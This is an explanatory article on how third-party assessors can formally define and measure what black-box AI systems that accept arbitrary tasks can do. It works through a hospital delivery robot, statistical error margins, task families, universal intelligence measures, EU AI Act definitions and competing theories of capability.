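# Formal definitions of third-party assessment for black-box AI systems that accept arbitrary tasks

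## Why systems that accept any task are hard to assess from outside

Third-party assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an examination by a party other than the company that built or operates the system. Buyers and regulators ask for such assessments because the company has a stake in the result and often keeps the details of the system confidential. Engineers have long assessed machines with one function by writing down what the machine must do and under which conditions, then checking that it does so. This procedure does not fit much of current AI, because users give the system goals that nobody listed in advance, and the system works out its own way of reaching them. Formal definitions of assessment state exactly what an outsider can conclude about such a system, from which tests, and how confidently.

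In *Safety Beyond Verification* (2024), Siddharth Srivastava and Georgios Fainekos give the example of a hospital robot. Its makers can limit how fast it moves, but a hospital also needs to know whether it could bring critical medication to the wrong room, and whether staff could rely on it to deliver a life-saving drug in an emergency. A hospital considering buying the robot might hire a testing laboratory to find out. The laboratory could give orders to the robot, or to a simulation of it, and watch what happens, but it could not see the software.

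### The basic terms

The company that sells the robot is the provider. The laboratory is the assessor, the party that tests the system and reports on it, and it is a third party in the plain sense that it is not the provider. (How independent it has to be matters once a provider has reason to mislead it, which a later section takes up.)

A laboratory testing a robot as a black box sees only its inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a model through an external interface without inspecting its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its intermediate computations, and describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations. The nurse who uses the robot is in no better position to assess it. *Sample Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* (Verma, 2023)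 notes that most users did not design their AI system and lack the skill to follow its inner workings, and that most non-experts do not know which questions to ask about its limits.

A taskable AI system tries to carry out whatever task its user sets. Srivastava (2021), in *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI*, gives as examples a household robot that can lay the table or do the laundry and a digital assistant that plans a holiday around its user's preferences. He observes that older automated systems have a well-defined boundary of use cases, which makes it easier to classify them as safe or unsafe. For example, an assessor of a robot vacuum cleaner may need to check whether it tugs at cables on the floor, but not whether it can safely fetch insulin.

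Assessment is the broadest of several related terms. Brundage and colleagues use it for any effort, rigorous or informal, to determine the properties of an AI system or its developer. Verification, in the engineering sense, checks a system against the specification its builders worked to, while validation checks whether it meets the needs of a particular intended use. According to *Outline* (2025), a proposal by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for a standard on AI testing, validation in practice requires knowledge of the use case and insight into the user, and verification does not. The laboratory verifies the robot by measuring its top speed against the figure in the design documents, and validates it by finding out whether the night staff of this hospital can depend on it for insulin.

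Benchmarking runs a system on a fixed set of problems and scores the results. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, classes it as one kind of black-box assessment, alongside judgement by humans and matches between systems. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so the laboratory's robot trials would be only part of one.

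Organizations and researchers use the terms for assessment differently. Brundage and colleagues treat audits as a kind of assessment, whereas the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, excludes auditing from the scope of its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Brundage and colleagues also use "verification" for confirming any specific claim, such as the amount of computing power used in training. When NIST published its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) in August 2026, it was still asking for comments on what testing, evaluation, validation and verification mean.

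### The argument that verification is not enough

Srivastava and Fainekos start from the premise that verification requires someone to specify which properties the system should have. In conventional engineering this is the designer, a term they use for the whole organisation responsible for the product. The designers of an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead, can define a safe distance and revise the design until the car keeps it. Designers also decide early where the product has to work. According to Dietterich's talk *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), the first step of traditional safety engineering is to define the operational design domain, the range of conditions the system must handle.

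The designer of a taskable system does not know in advance exactly what the system will have to do. A robot's maker may not know what a nurse in a particular hospital will ask for, and knows even less about which movements will count as doing it properly. Systems that learn add to the difficulty because they drift away from the version their designers tested, but the argument of Srivastava and Fainekos also covers systems that never change after delivery. The code that exists at design time is a planning or learning algorithm. That algorithm later computes the controller that drives the wheels, for one task in one building, and nobody can inspect that controller before the task exists.

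Verification is therefore limited to properties that should hold in every task and environment, such as the robot's maximum speed and acceleration. It excludes whether the drug reaches the right room, because the right room depends on the order.

A designer asks whether an implementation meets its specification under stated assumptions about the environment. Srivastava and Fainekos instead ask the user's question, whether the system is safe for the task this user has in mind, in the place where the user means to run it. The answer may differ from one hospital ward to the next. They contrast this with car repair. A driver who feels the brakes vibrate can stop at any local garage, because cars of one model have the same finite set of parts and the mechanic has seen the fault before. If AI systems adapt to their own users and surroundings, an engineering team would have to examine each one separately,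 and its findings would not easily transfer to the next.

Many safety properties apply to every task, and an engineer may argue that these matter most. For example, a hospital robot must not run into a patient, whatever a nurse orders it to do. Srivastava and Fainekos agree that such properties are necessary and that designers can verify them, but argue that they are not sufficient. A robot that obeys a speed limit can still take a drug to the wrong bed, or fail to deliver it because it never leaves its charging dock.

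A planning program can come with a proof that any plan it returns reaches the goal it was given. Such a proof cannot guarantee that a robot delivers every item to the room its user intended, because it takes the goal and the map of the building as given, and a wrong delivery may start with a misheard room number or a map that predates last week's ward move. Srivastava and Fainekos count the translation of a user's inexact instruction into a precise goal among the problems that assessment has to address. Systems built on large neural networks usually lack even this kind of proof, and NIST notes that formal verification of large models is not generally achievable. Model checking, which searches all possible executions of a system for a violation, needs a well-defined rule for which state can follow which, and *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents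 built on large language models have no such rule.

When a deployment is narrow, people can write at least a partial specification beforehand, because some rules hold for every task within an organisation. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that must never approve a loan above the applicant's debt-to-income threshold, and proposes taking such rules from the formal vocabularies in which enterprises describe their business. Hospitals have similar rules, for instance about allergies. But these rules cover only part of what users will ask for, and even for that part the paper draws on work that bounds the probability of unsafe behaviour rather than trying to prove it impossible.

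Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, share much of the diagnosis but draw a different conclusion. They write that when a system has a specific purpose, engineers can identify its hazards and derive how dependable it has to be. For a general agent that is little more than a language model with prompts and tools, correctness is hard to specify and check. But they don't think testing from outside is enough, because assurance requires knowing how a system works and how it fails. Since nobody knows this about the AI component, they argue that the surrounding system should treat it as untrusted and check its output while it runs. In the hospital, a bedside scanner might compare the label on the drug with the patient's wristband. It would catch many wrong deliveries whatever the robot's software does, which testing before purchase can't guarantee.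 It would not help when a drug never arrives, and somebody would still have to decide what it should compare. Srivastava and Fainekos also favour runtime monitoring, so they disagree with Bloomfield and Rushby mostly about how much to rely on outside tests.

The knowledge needed to write a specification is split between different parties. According to NIST, a model developer understands the model deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will apply it. The end user knows the requirements and the context but lacks the technical insight. An assessor has to combine their knowledge through whatever interface the provider offers. Srivastava suggests that a minimal interface may be enough, one that lets the assessor connect the system to a simulator, give it high-level instructions and record its responses. This is one of the ideas behind the query-based methods described in a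 later section. Software can do some of the assessor's work, but so far people still have to set its scope. *AutoODD* (2025) describes a tool in which a language-model agent chooses test scenarios for a black-box system. The tool's developers tried it on robots, and a human expert still had to define the space of inputs from which the agent chose.

### A population of tasks, and an estimate with an error margin

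A laboratory cannot test a system on every task a hospital might give it. It can test some tasks, but it needs basic probability to draw conclusions about the rest.

Take a set of tasks M and a rule R that scores the system's performance on each task μ. Let the score be 1 if the right drug reaches the right room in time, and 0 otherwise. The same order may succeed on one day and fail on another, so the useful quantity is the expected score E[R(μ)], the average over many repetitions; with scores of 0 and 1 it is simply the probability of success. Now let p(μ) be the share of all orders that are of kind μ. These shares form a distribution over tasks. In the notation of Hernández-Orallo, slightly shortened, average-case performance is

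Φ = Σ p(μ) · E[R(μ)], summed over all tasks μ in M,

and worst-case performance is the smallest E[R(μ)] in M. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital places three kinds of order:

| Kind of delivery | Share of orders | Probability of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, by day | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.693 |
| Routine, by night | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.240 |
| Emergency | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 |

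The products add up to an average-case performance of 0.963, and the worst case is 0.60. If the robot moves unchanged to a department where 60% of orders are emergencies and the other two kinds make up 20% each, its average falls to 0.75.

The laboratory does not know the probabilities of success, so it has to estimate them. It draws orders independently at random according to the shares, runs them and takes the mean score. If 385 of 400 deliveries succeed, the mean is 0.9625. The standard error, which measures how far such a mean typically lies from the true value, is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number. Here the standard deviation is √(0.9625 × 0.0375), or about 0.19, and dividing by √400 = 20 gives a standard error of about 0.0095. Roughly two standard errors on either side of the mean give a 95% confidence interval, from about 0.944 to 0.981.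 If the laboratory repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of its intervals would contain the true average. Later sections write such statements as (ε, δ) guarantees, meaning that the estimate lies within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. In this example ε is about 0.02 and δ is 0.05, but the guarantee is only approximate because the calculation uses a bell curve to approximate the distribution of the mean. Halving ε takes four times as many deliveries.

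Trials can easily fail to be independent, which widens the margin of error. If the 400 deliveries are split evenly among 20 wards, and the robot either always succeeds or always fails in a given ward because of its map, the laboratory has in effect made only 20 observations, and the margin grows from about 2 percentage points to about 8. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a language-model test as random draws from a larger unseen population, and reports that standard errors that account for such clusters can be over three times the naive ones. Many published comparisons have no error margin. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, re-analysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

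An error margin also depends on what the claim is about. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across all similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have a wider margin because they must also account for chance in which questions were included in the test. In NIST's data on 22 language models, some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For the robot, benchmark accuracy corresponds to performance on these 400 orders, and generalized accuracy to performance on all the orders the hospital will ever place.

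The hospital wants the second claim, which presupposes that somebody knows p, but the designer of a taskable system does not. The hospital could supply last year's delivery records, but those list what staff asked of human porters, and people may ask other things of a robot. Letting the provider choose p is worse. Hernández-Orallo warns that researchers who pick the test problems for their own method can bias the selection so far that an average-case evaluation becomes a best-case one. A formal definition of assessment therefore has to fix the tasks and their distribution as well as the score.

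Even a correct p is more useful for answering the hospital's question than the nurse's. Only about 20 of the 400 random orders will be emergencies. If 12 of those succeed, the estimated success rate for emergencies is 0.60, plus or minus about 0.21. The laboratory therefore knows the overall average to within 2 points but cannot tell whether the robot fails one emergency in five or three in five.

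## What a formal definition of assessment must contain

A hospital can conclude little from the laboratory's success rate of 0.9625 unless it knows which orders the laboratory gave the robot, what the laboratory counted as a success, and which version of the software it tested. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines assessment with a separate component for each of these choices. It treats assessment as inference, in which the assessor sees a finite number of responses and draws a conclusion about a task family, meaning every task the claim covers.

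### The parts of the definition

Wu and colleagues call the system under test the model, f, which takes an input and returns an output. The same input may produce different outputs, but the probability of each output stays the same throughout the assessment. Nobody retrains f, modifies it or looks inside it.

An item is one concrete thing to put to the system, such as a question, a prompt or a situation. A task t is a pair (Qₜ, φₜ), where Qₜ is a probability distribution over items and φₜ is a judge, a rule that turns an item and the system's output into a score. Running the task once takes three steps:

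1. Draw an item I from Qₜ.
2. Give I to the system f, which returns an output O.
3. Compute the response L = φₜ(I, O).

The assessor sees only L. Over many repetitions, L follows what Wu and colleagues call the task-response distribution, which depends on both the task and the system. If L is a number, its mean is the task risk, rₜ(f). L usually counts errors, so a lower risk is better. The robot succeeds in 60% of emergency deliveries, so its risk on that task is 0.40.

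A capability is then any quantity C(f) that depends only on the system's task-response distributions across the task family T. (Other researchers use the word differently, as the next section explains.) The same robot has many capabilities in this sense. One is its risk profile, which lists a risk of 0.01 for daytime deliveries, 0.04 for night deliveries and 0.40 for emergency deliveries. Another is its worst-case risk, 0.40. A third is its average risk weighted by the hospital's mix of orders, 0.037.

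The evaluation protocol specifies how to test. It consists of a rule for choosing the items to try and an estimator that turns the record of items and responses into an estimate Ĉ. The rule may use chance, may take earlier responses into account, and may choose items from outside the task family. For example, the laboratory could send the robot around with empty boxes to learn how it handles lifts.

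The guarantee needs a class F of systems that f might belong to, and a distance d between the estimate and the truth. A protocol (ε, δ)-evaluates the capability C over F if, for every f in F,

Pr( d(Ĉ, C(f)) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability accounts for randomness in the sampling and in the system's responses. It is not the probability that this particular robot is safe.

Wu and colleagues use addition as one of their examples. Each pair of numbers is a separate task, with a distribution that always returns that pair.

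| Part | Hospital robot | Language model doing addition |
|---|---|---|
| System | The robot with a given software version and map | The model with given settings and no calculator |
| Item | One order, and the state of the building when it arrives | Two numbers a and b, in a prompt asking for their sum |
| Task | Night deliveries: a distribution over such orders, and the judge | One pair (a, b), and the judge |
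| Judge | 0 if the right drug reaches the right room in time, otherwise 1 | 0 if the output is a + b, otherwise 1 |
| Task-response distribution | At night, 1 with probability 0.04 | 1 with the probability that the model gets this sum wrong |
| Task family | Daytime, night and emergency deliveries | All pairs of natural numbers |
| Capability | Average risk, weighted by the hospital's mix of orders | Highest risk on any pair |
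| Protocol | Run 400 random orders and report the mean | Try some random pairs and report the highest failure rate |
| Guarantee | Within about 0.02, with probability 0.95 | None without further assumptions about the model |

The last cell is empty-handed because a model can be wrong on exactly the pairs that nobody tried. A later section gives the theorem.

### What goes wrong when a part is missing

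A formal definition of assessment must identify the exact system tested, including its version and tools. If the provider installs an update after 200 of the 400 deliveries, and the old version succeeds 98% of the time and the new one 90%, a laboratory that does not record the change will report a success rate of about 94%, which neither version has. A language model with a calculator is likewise a different system from the same model without one. A robot that learns from every order has no fixed task-response distribution unless the assessor resets it between trials or treats its history as part of the item.

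For addition, the choice of distribution can hide a failure. If an assessor uniformly draws pairs of numbers with up to ten digits each, both numbers will have nine or ten digits about 98% of the time. Suppose a model gets a sum wrong exactly when both numbers are below 1,000. The assessor would draw such a pair once in 100 trillion draws on average, and would report a practically perfect score. Yet someone who used the model to add up a grocery bill would get a wrong answer every time. If the assessor instead treats each pair as its own task and reports the worst-case risk, the same model gets the worst possible score, 1. A report that stated only "accuracy on ten-digit addition" would be compatible with both results.

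Judges also make more mundane errors. A program that compares strings may reject "1,234" because it expects "1234". A judge that relies on the robot's own log might record a success when the drug is at the wrong bed. Extra trials make the measured success rate more precise but do not remove such errors. If the judge wrongly fails one correct delivery in twenty, a true success rate of 0.963 becomes a measured rate of about 0.915.

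The judge also limits what a capability can include. Under this definition, two systems with the same task-response distributions have the same capabilities, even if they work differently inside. If a robot delivers every drug on time but leaves the medicine drawer unlocked on the way, the unlocked drawer affects the capabilities that the laboratory could report only if the judge checks it. A hospital that cares about the drawer has to ask for this check before the tests begin.

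If the protocol is not stated, a provider can repeat a test until the system passes. Suppose a robot has a true success rate of 90% and passes if at least 19 out of 20 deliveries succeed. It has a 39% chance of passing a single test. If the provider can run the test five times and submit the best result, the chance rises to 92%. The record of a passing run looks the same either way, so the hospital cannot tell which happened without knowing the provider's rule for choosing what to run and when to stop.

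The distance d and the class F are easy to overlook in the guarantee. The last section showed that the laboratory's estimate for emergencies could be off by 0.21. If d is the largest error on any task, the whole risk profile is then off by at least 0.21. If d averages the errors according to the mix of orders, emergencies contribute only about 0.01, because they are 5% of orders. The class F limits which systems the guarantee covers. An assessor might assume that the robot's failures have nothing to do with room numbers, test it in a few rooms and generalise to the rest. If the robot has one room wrong on its map, it does not belong to F, and the guarantee does not apply to it even if every calculation was correct.

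### Four ways to fix a family of arbitrary tasks

Wu and colleagues assume that the assessor knows the whole task family when designing the protocol. They leave partially specified families, and families the assessor has to learn, for future work. But a taskable system is one whose tasks nobody knows beforehand, so the assumption seems to exclude the systems that most need assessing.

The conflict is only partial, because an assessor can know a family of tasks without knowing each of its members. For example, "all pairs of natural numbers" exactly describes an infinite family of addition problems, including sums that no one has ever written down. "Whatever the staff may ask" is not precise enough for an assessor to draw a request at random or decide what would count as success. There are at least four ways to replace it with something more usable.

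The simplest way to specify the tasks is with a finite list. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, contains a proposal by outside researchers for identifying the most capable models this way. An assessor would run each model on a set of public benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming, then combine the scores in a weighted sum. The weights would come from principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores along which models differ most. The authorities would set a threshold with the help of a reference model, and experts would revise the approach every six months.

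The assessor knows such a family completely and may be able to test all of it. But the claim covers only what is on the list, which is why the list needs revising twice a year. A provider can also prepare for a published list. Hernández-Orallo notes that psychologists keep their tests from the people who will take them, whereas AI researchers usually use public collections of problems. He suggests generating problems on the spot, which requires a program that defines both the set of problems and their probabilities.

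Such a generator replaces the list with a distribution. When nobody knows the right distribution, the assessor can use a set of distributions and make a claim about each. Wu and colleagues call these distributions environments, and allow infinitely many of them. The hospital might not know what share of its orders will be emergencies next year, so the set could contain every possible mix of daytime, night and emergency deliveries. The assessor can cover every mix by measuring three success rates, one for each kind of delivery, because the rate under any mix is a weighted average of those three. If the assessor knows each of them to within 5 percentage points, it also knows the rate for every mix to within 5 points. For that precision, though, the laboratory would have to draw the three kinds separately and test about 380 emergency deliveries, instead of the 20 or so that came up by chance.

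This removes the need to predict how often each kind of order will occur. It does not help with a new kind of order, such as a request to fetch a patient's glasses from home, which no mix of drug deliveries includes. If the nature of emergencies changed, the estimate for them would also become invalid. Wu and colleagues also show that the number of tests can grow with the number of environments when the environments have little in common, as a later section describes.

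A third option is to fix a vocabulary and include every goal that a user can express in it. For the robot, the vocabulary might consist of statements of the form "item x is in room y". With 10 items and 30 rooms, there are 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, goals that specify a room for every item. Nobody has to list them or guess which ones the staff will want. The vocabulary also supplies most of the judge, because the robot has succeeded if the statements in the goal are true at the end. The section after next describes how query-based methods use such a vocabulary.

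A user may care about things the vocabulary cannot express. For example, "Item x is in room y" cannot express that the robot should not wake the patient. Srivastava and Fainekos regard it as an open question how to work out, with the user's help, which safety properties matter for the user's task, so a vocabulary fixed in advance is bound to miss some of them. The vocabulary also does not specify how often each goal will come up, so the assessor still needs a distribution to report an average. To claim anything about all 590 trillion goals, the assessor has to assume some regularity in how the system behaves. For a language model, the vocabulary could be English, but then the statements would no longer come with a test of whether they are true.

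### All computable tasks

The most ambitious option is to include every task that a computer could set. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) does this to define intelligence for machines of any kind. In its framework, an agent and an environment take turns, with the agent sending an action and the environment returning an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, so one can pose any game or puzzle by choosing what the environment rewards. Legg and Hutter considered telling the agent its goal in words, as one would with a robot that takes orders, but thought that this presupposed too much about the agent.

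They consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and write V(π, μ) for the total that agent π can expect in environment μ. The universal intelligence of π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all such computable environments μ.

This has the same form as the hospital's average success rate, but with the weight 2^(−K(μ)) instead of a share of orders. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on an idealised computer called the reference machine. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

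Some environments have to count for more than others, because no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many of them. Hernández-Orallo discusses a further reason. By the no-free-lunch theorems, no method does better than any other on average if the set contains all possible problems and each problem is as likely as its opposite. An assessor who weighted tasks this way would give every system the same score. Hernández-Orallo thinks it implausible that real-world problems meet this condition.

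Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Weighting by simplicity rewards agents that, on average, apply the razor correctly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts measuring performance across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

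A universal family covers unforeseen tasks by including every computable task, but a hospital would learn little from the score. Legg and Hutter calculate that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very low universal intelligence, because chess carries little weight and Deep Blue does nothing useful elsewhere. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. By the same reasoning, a robot that made every delivery correctly but could do nothing else would score badly.

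No one can compute the score exactly either, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable and can only be approximated. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

The choice of reference machine raises a more basic objection. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a constant number of bits, and Legg and Hutter expected this constant to be small for reasonable machines. But K is in the exponent, so a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice can make high-scoring agents score low and low-scoring agents score high. For example, suppose an agent always opens with action a. In one possible environment, opening with a leads to zero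 reward forever, and any other opening leads to full reward forever. A reference machine can be chosen that gives this environment 99% of the weight and shares the remaining 1% among all the others in their old proportions. The agent then scores at most 0.01, however well it does elsewhere, while any agent that opens differently scores at least 0.99.

The trick works even against AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original machine. Leike and Hutter also show that any computable agent, including one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable choice of machine.

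Leike and Hutter agree that the reference machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no criterion that identifies the natural ones. One could require that the new machine and a standard one can each imitate the other with a short program, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine. The requirement is also weak. In the example above, every ordinary environment keeps a hundredth of its old weight, which is equivalent to making its program less than seven bits longer. In a third-party assessment, whoever chose the reference machine could therefore determine which system scored highest. The parties could prevent this by agreeing on a machine before the tests, but the score would still be arbitrary.

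Of the four options, the vocabulary helps most with unforeseen tasks, because the hospital needs to know only the words its staff will use in orders, not the orders themselves. When an order arrives, the robot or a supervising program can also check whether the vocabulary covers it and call a human if it does not, whereas no check can show that a single order comes from the right distribution. But a buyer who wants to know how often the robot will fail needs probabilities, so a sensible definition might use a vocabulary to limit which tasks are covered and add a set of distributions over those tasks.

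### What European law means by "general-purpose"

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one with "significant generality" that can do "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this definition. It resembles Legg and Hutter's informal idea of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter then specified the range of environments and how much weight each one gets. The Act doesn't specify the range of tasks or their weights, and it doesn't define "competently", which would require a judge and a pass mark.

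According to *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, the definition of a general-purpose AI model should rest on the model's key functional characteristics. In practice, the European Commission starts with training compute. Its *General FAQ* gives an indicative criterion that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (elementary calculations) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Large models that lack generality and smaller models that have it can be exceptions. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding. Training compute is easy to state and check, but it is not a capability in Wu and colleagues' sense, because two models can use the same amount and respond quite differently.

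Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) set out to turn the legal wording into a way to categorise models in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Joint Research Centre. According to *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, the approach breaks the Act's definition into measurable elements, assesses a model in four cognitive domains, including quantitative and logical reasoning, and combines the results into one measure of generality. This replaces the open-ended range of tasks with a short list of abilities, and an assessor then has to show that the list is the right one.

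The Act is more definite about AI systems than about models. It defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider therefore chooses the task family. This works for a machine that sorts X-rays, but if the sales material promises a robot that helps with whatever a hospital ward needs, the intended purpose is too vague to specify the tasks.

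### Properties that a definition needs

Wu and colleagues conclude that a guarantee should clearly state its assumptions about the task family. For a taskable system, that statement should be precise enough for a third party to decide whether a given order falls under the claim and whether the system carried it out. A claim about an average must also include the weights.

A definition must also state what access the assessor has to the system. Wu and colleagues let a protocol put any items to the system, in any finite number of queries. In practice, a laboratory may be unable to stage an emergency on a working ward, and the provider of a language model may refuse some prompts or cap their number. But Wu and colleagues let the assessor see only the judge's score, while real assessors usually see the whole output and can have a second judge review it. The laboratory should therefore record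 which queries it could make and how many, what it got back, and whether it could reset the system between queries.

The statement of error consists of ε, δ, the distance d and the class F of systems for which the guarantee holds. The class matters as much as the numbers, because black-box tests often cannot confirm that the system belongs to it. In the hospital example, the assumption that room numbers make no difference needs a justification other than the few rooms the laboratory tried.

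A formal definition must also specify the identity of the system. Srivastava and Fainekos observe that providers already update AI systems after delivery, which can leave users unable to tell whether the new version still does what they need. Under the definition of Wu and colleagues, a capability estimate may become outdated whenever an update changes any task-response distribution in the family. European law sets higher thresholds for what counts as a significant change. Under the EU AI Act, a change is a substantial modification only if it is unplanned and either affects a system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. For general-purpose models, the European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A much smaller modification could change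 how the model adds numbers. Testing everything again after every update would be wasteful, so Srivastava and Fainekos recommend differential assessment, which concentrates on what has changed. They report that early work found it more efficient, but that much remains to be done before it is practical.

Finally, a definition should allow for a provider who may not cooperate. The definition of Wu and colleagues includes a fixed system and an assessor but no provider. Suppose the provider sends the laboratory a specially tuned robot g and sells the hospital an ordinary robot f. The laboratory's guarantee holds for C(g), and more trials of g will not extend it to C(f). A provider could also decline inconvenient queries, or train the system on the test items if it knew them. To cover such cases, the definition has to list what the provider can do and require the guarantee to hold whichever of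 these things the provider does. Otherwise there must be a separate reason to believe that g and f are the same, for instance that the laboratory bought its robot anonymously from the stock that hospitals buy from.

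## What it means to say that a system can do a task

Under the formal definition in the last section, a capability is any quantity determined by a system's scored responses. Researchers also use the word in other senses, which can lead to different verdicts on the same system. A laboratory that reports "the robot can deliver drugs at night" may mean that the robot usually did so in tests, or that it would do so under the right conditions. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that evaluators should state which theory of capability they rely on, because a score is evidence of capability only if one assumes such a theory.

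Four imaginary language models show where the theories differ. An assessor wants to know whether each model can add two two-digit numbers. There are 8,100 such sums, and a published test contains 100 of them. Half of the questions use a plus sign, and half describe the sum in words.

- The wording-sensitive model is right 98% of the time if the question has a plus sign, and 10% of the time if it doesn't.
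- The refusing model declines nine questions in ten, at random. When it answers, it is right 98% of the time.
- The memorising model saw the published test in training and gets all 100 sums right. It gets 5% of other sums right.
- The one-in-a-hundred model gets any sum right with probability 0.01.

### Capability as a score

The simplest account equates capability with the average score. Jo and Wilson trace it to classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early 20th century. The theory treats an observed score φ as the sum of a true score θ and an error ε:

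φ = θ + ε.

The errors average zero and do not depend on θ, so the mean of many repeated scores approaches θ. On a test with many questions, θ is the average of the true scores on the individual questions, which treats every question as equally informative. Nearly all current AI evaluations report averages of this kind, according to Jo and Wilson.

If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, the four models' expected scores on the published test are 54%, 9.8%, 100% and 1%. Across all 8,100 sums, the memorising model's expected score drops to 6.2% and the others do not change. The memorising model therefore ranks first or third of the four, depending on the task family. Its 6.2% is also close to the refusing model's 9.8%, although a better prompt might fix the refusals but would not teach the memorising model to add.

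### Capability as a latent trait

Item response theory treats ability as a hidden number that the assessor estimates from right and wrong answers. In its two-parameter logistic form, the probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, which determines how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises as ability passes b. With a = 1, a system of ability 1 answers a question correctly with probability 0.88 at difficulty −1, 0.50 at difficulty 1, and 0.12 at difficulty 3.

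The assessor estimates θ as the value that makes the observed answers most likely. Suppose a test has two questions of difficulty 0, one with a = 1 and one with a = 2, and two systems each get one question right. The system that got the a = 2 question right has an estimated ability of 0.42, and the other has −0.42. The estimates differ because the a = 2 question is better evidence of ability. In Jo and Wilson's experiments, one model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the task with easier questions.

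This refinement adds little for the four adding models. If every sum has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, the ability estimate is just ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the share of correct answers. On the published test, the estimate is 0.16 for the wording-sensitive model, −2.2 for the refusing model and −4.6 for the one-in-a-hundred model. The memorising model has no finite estimate, because a higher ability θ always makes 100 correct answers out of 100 more likely.

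*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) objects to how AI researchers usually apply item response theory. These researchers often estimate question difficulty and system ability together, from a table of which systems passed which questions. A question then counts as difficult because many systems failed it, and a system counts as able because it passed questions that others failed. Adding stronger systems to the table can change the estimate for a system that has not changed. The difficulty estimate also doesn't show how to write another equally hard question. Voudouris and colleagues do not reject the formula itself, and they note that memory researchers sometimes use theory to predict which tasks will be harder before testing anyone.

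### Capability as a disposition

For Voudouris and colleagues, a capability is a disposition, like fragility. A wine glass is fragile because it would break if someone struck it hard enough, even if nobody ever does. They write a disposition as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the conditions π and the system's own hidden properties θ. Measuring one takes three steps:

1. Hypothesise which features of the situation causally affect the behaviour.
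2. Define and measure those features independently of how the system performs.
3. Vary the features and record how the probability of the behaviour changes.

The assessor first has to specify what the system includes, because a glass in a protective box behaves differently from the glass alone. The assessor can then measure how often the system succeeds as features of the task vary. For arithmetic, these features might be the number of digits, steps and carries. The results form a curve or surface, which the assessor can summarise, for instance as the largest number of steps at which the system is still right 90% of the time.

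Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark average to measuring the temperature of tea without a thermometer. Someone dips eight things into the cup, including a piece of chocolate and a hand, sees five of them react, and reports a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea produces more reactions, but the percentage also depends on which things the person happened to dip.

They also distinguish capabilities, which vary with the task demands that make a behaviour harder, from propensities, which vary with the incentives that make a system more or less inclined to produce it. The refusing model can therefore be very capable of addition but have a propensity to decline. Voudouris and colleagues regard the effect of wording on scores as a confound, so the wording-sensitive model can add too. The memorising model's success depends on whether a sum was in its training data rather than on how hard the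 sum is. Dispositions come in degrees, so the one-in-a-hundred model has at most a very weak capability.

Forming the hypothesis in step 1 is the hard part because, as Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a mature theory of what makes a problem difficult for a language model. An assessor who varied the digits and carries but always used a plus sign would never discover that wording matters. For a taskable system, the assessor might need a new hypothesis for each kind of task.

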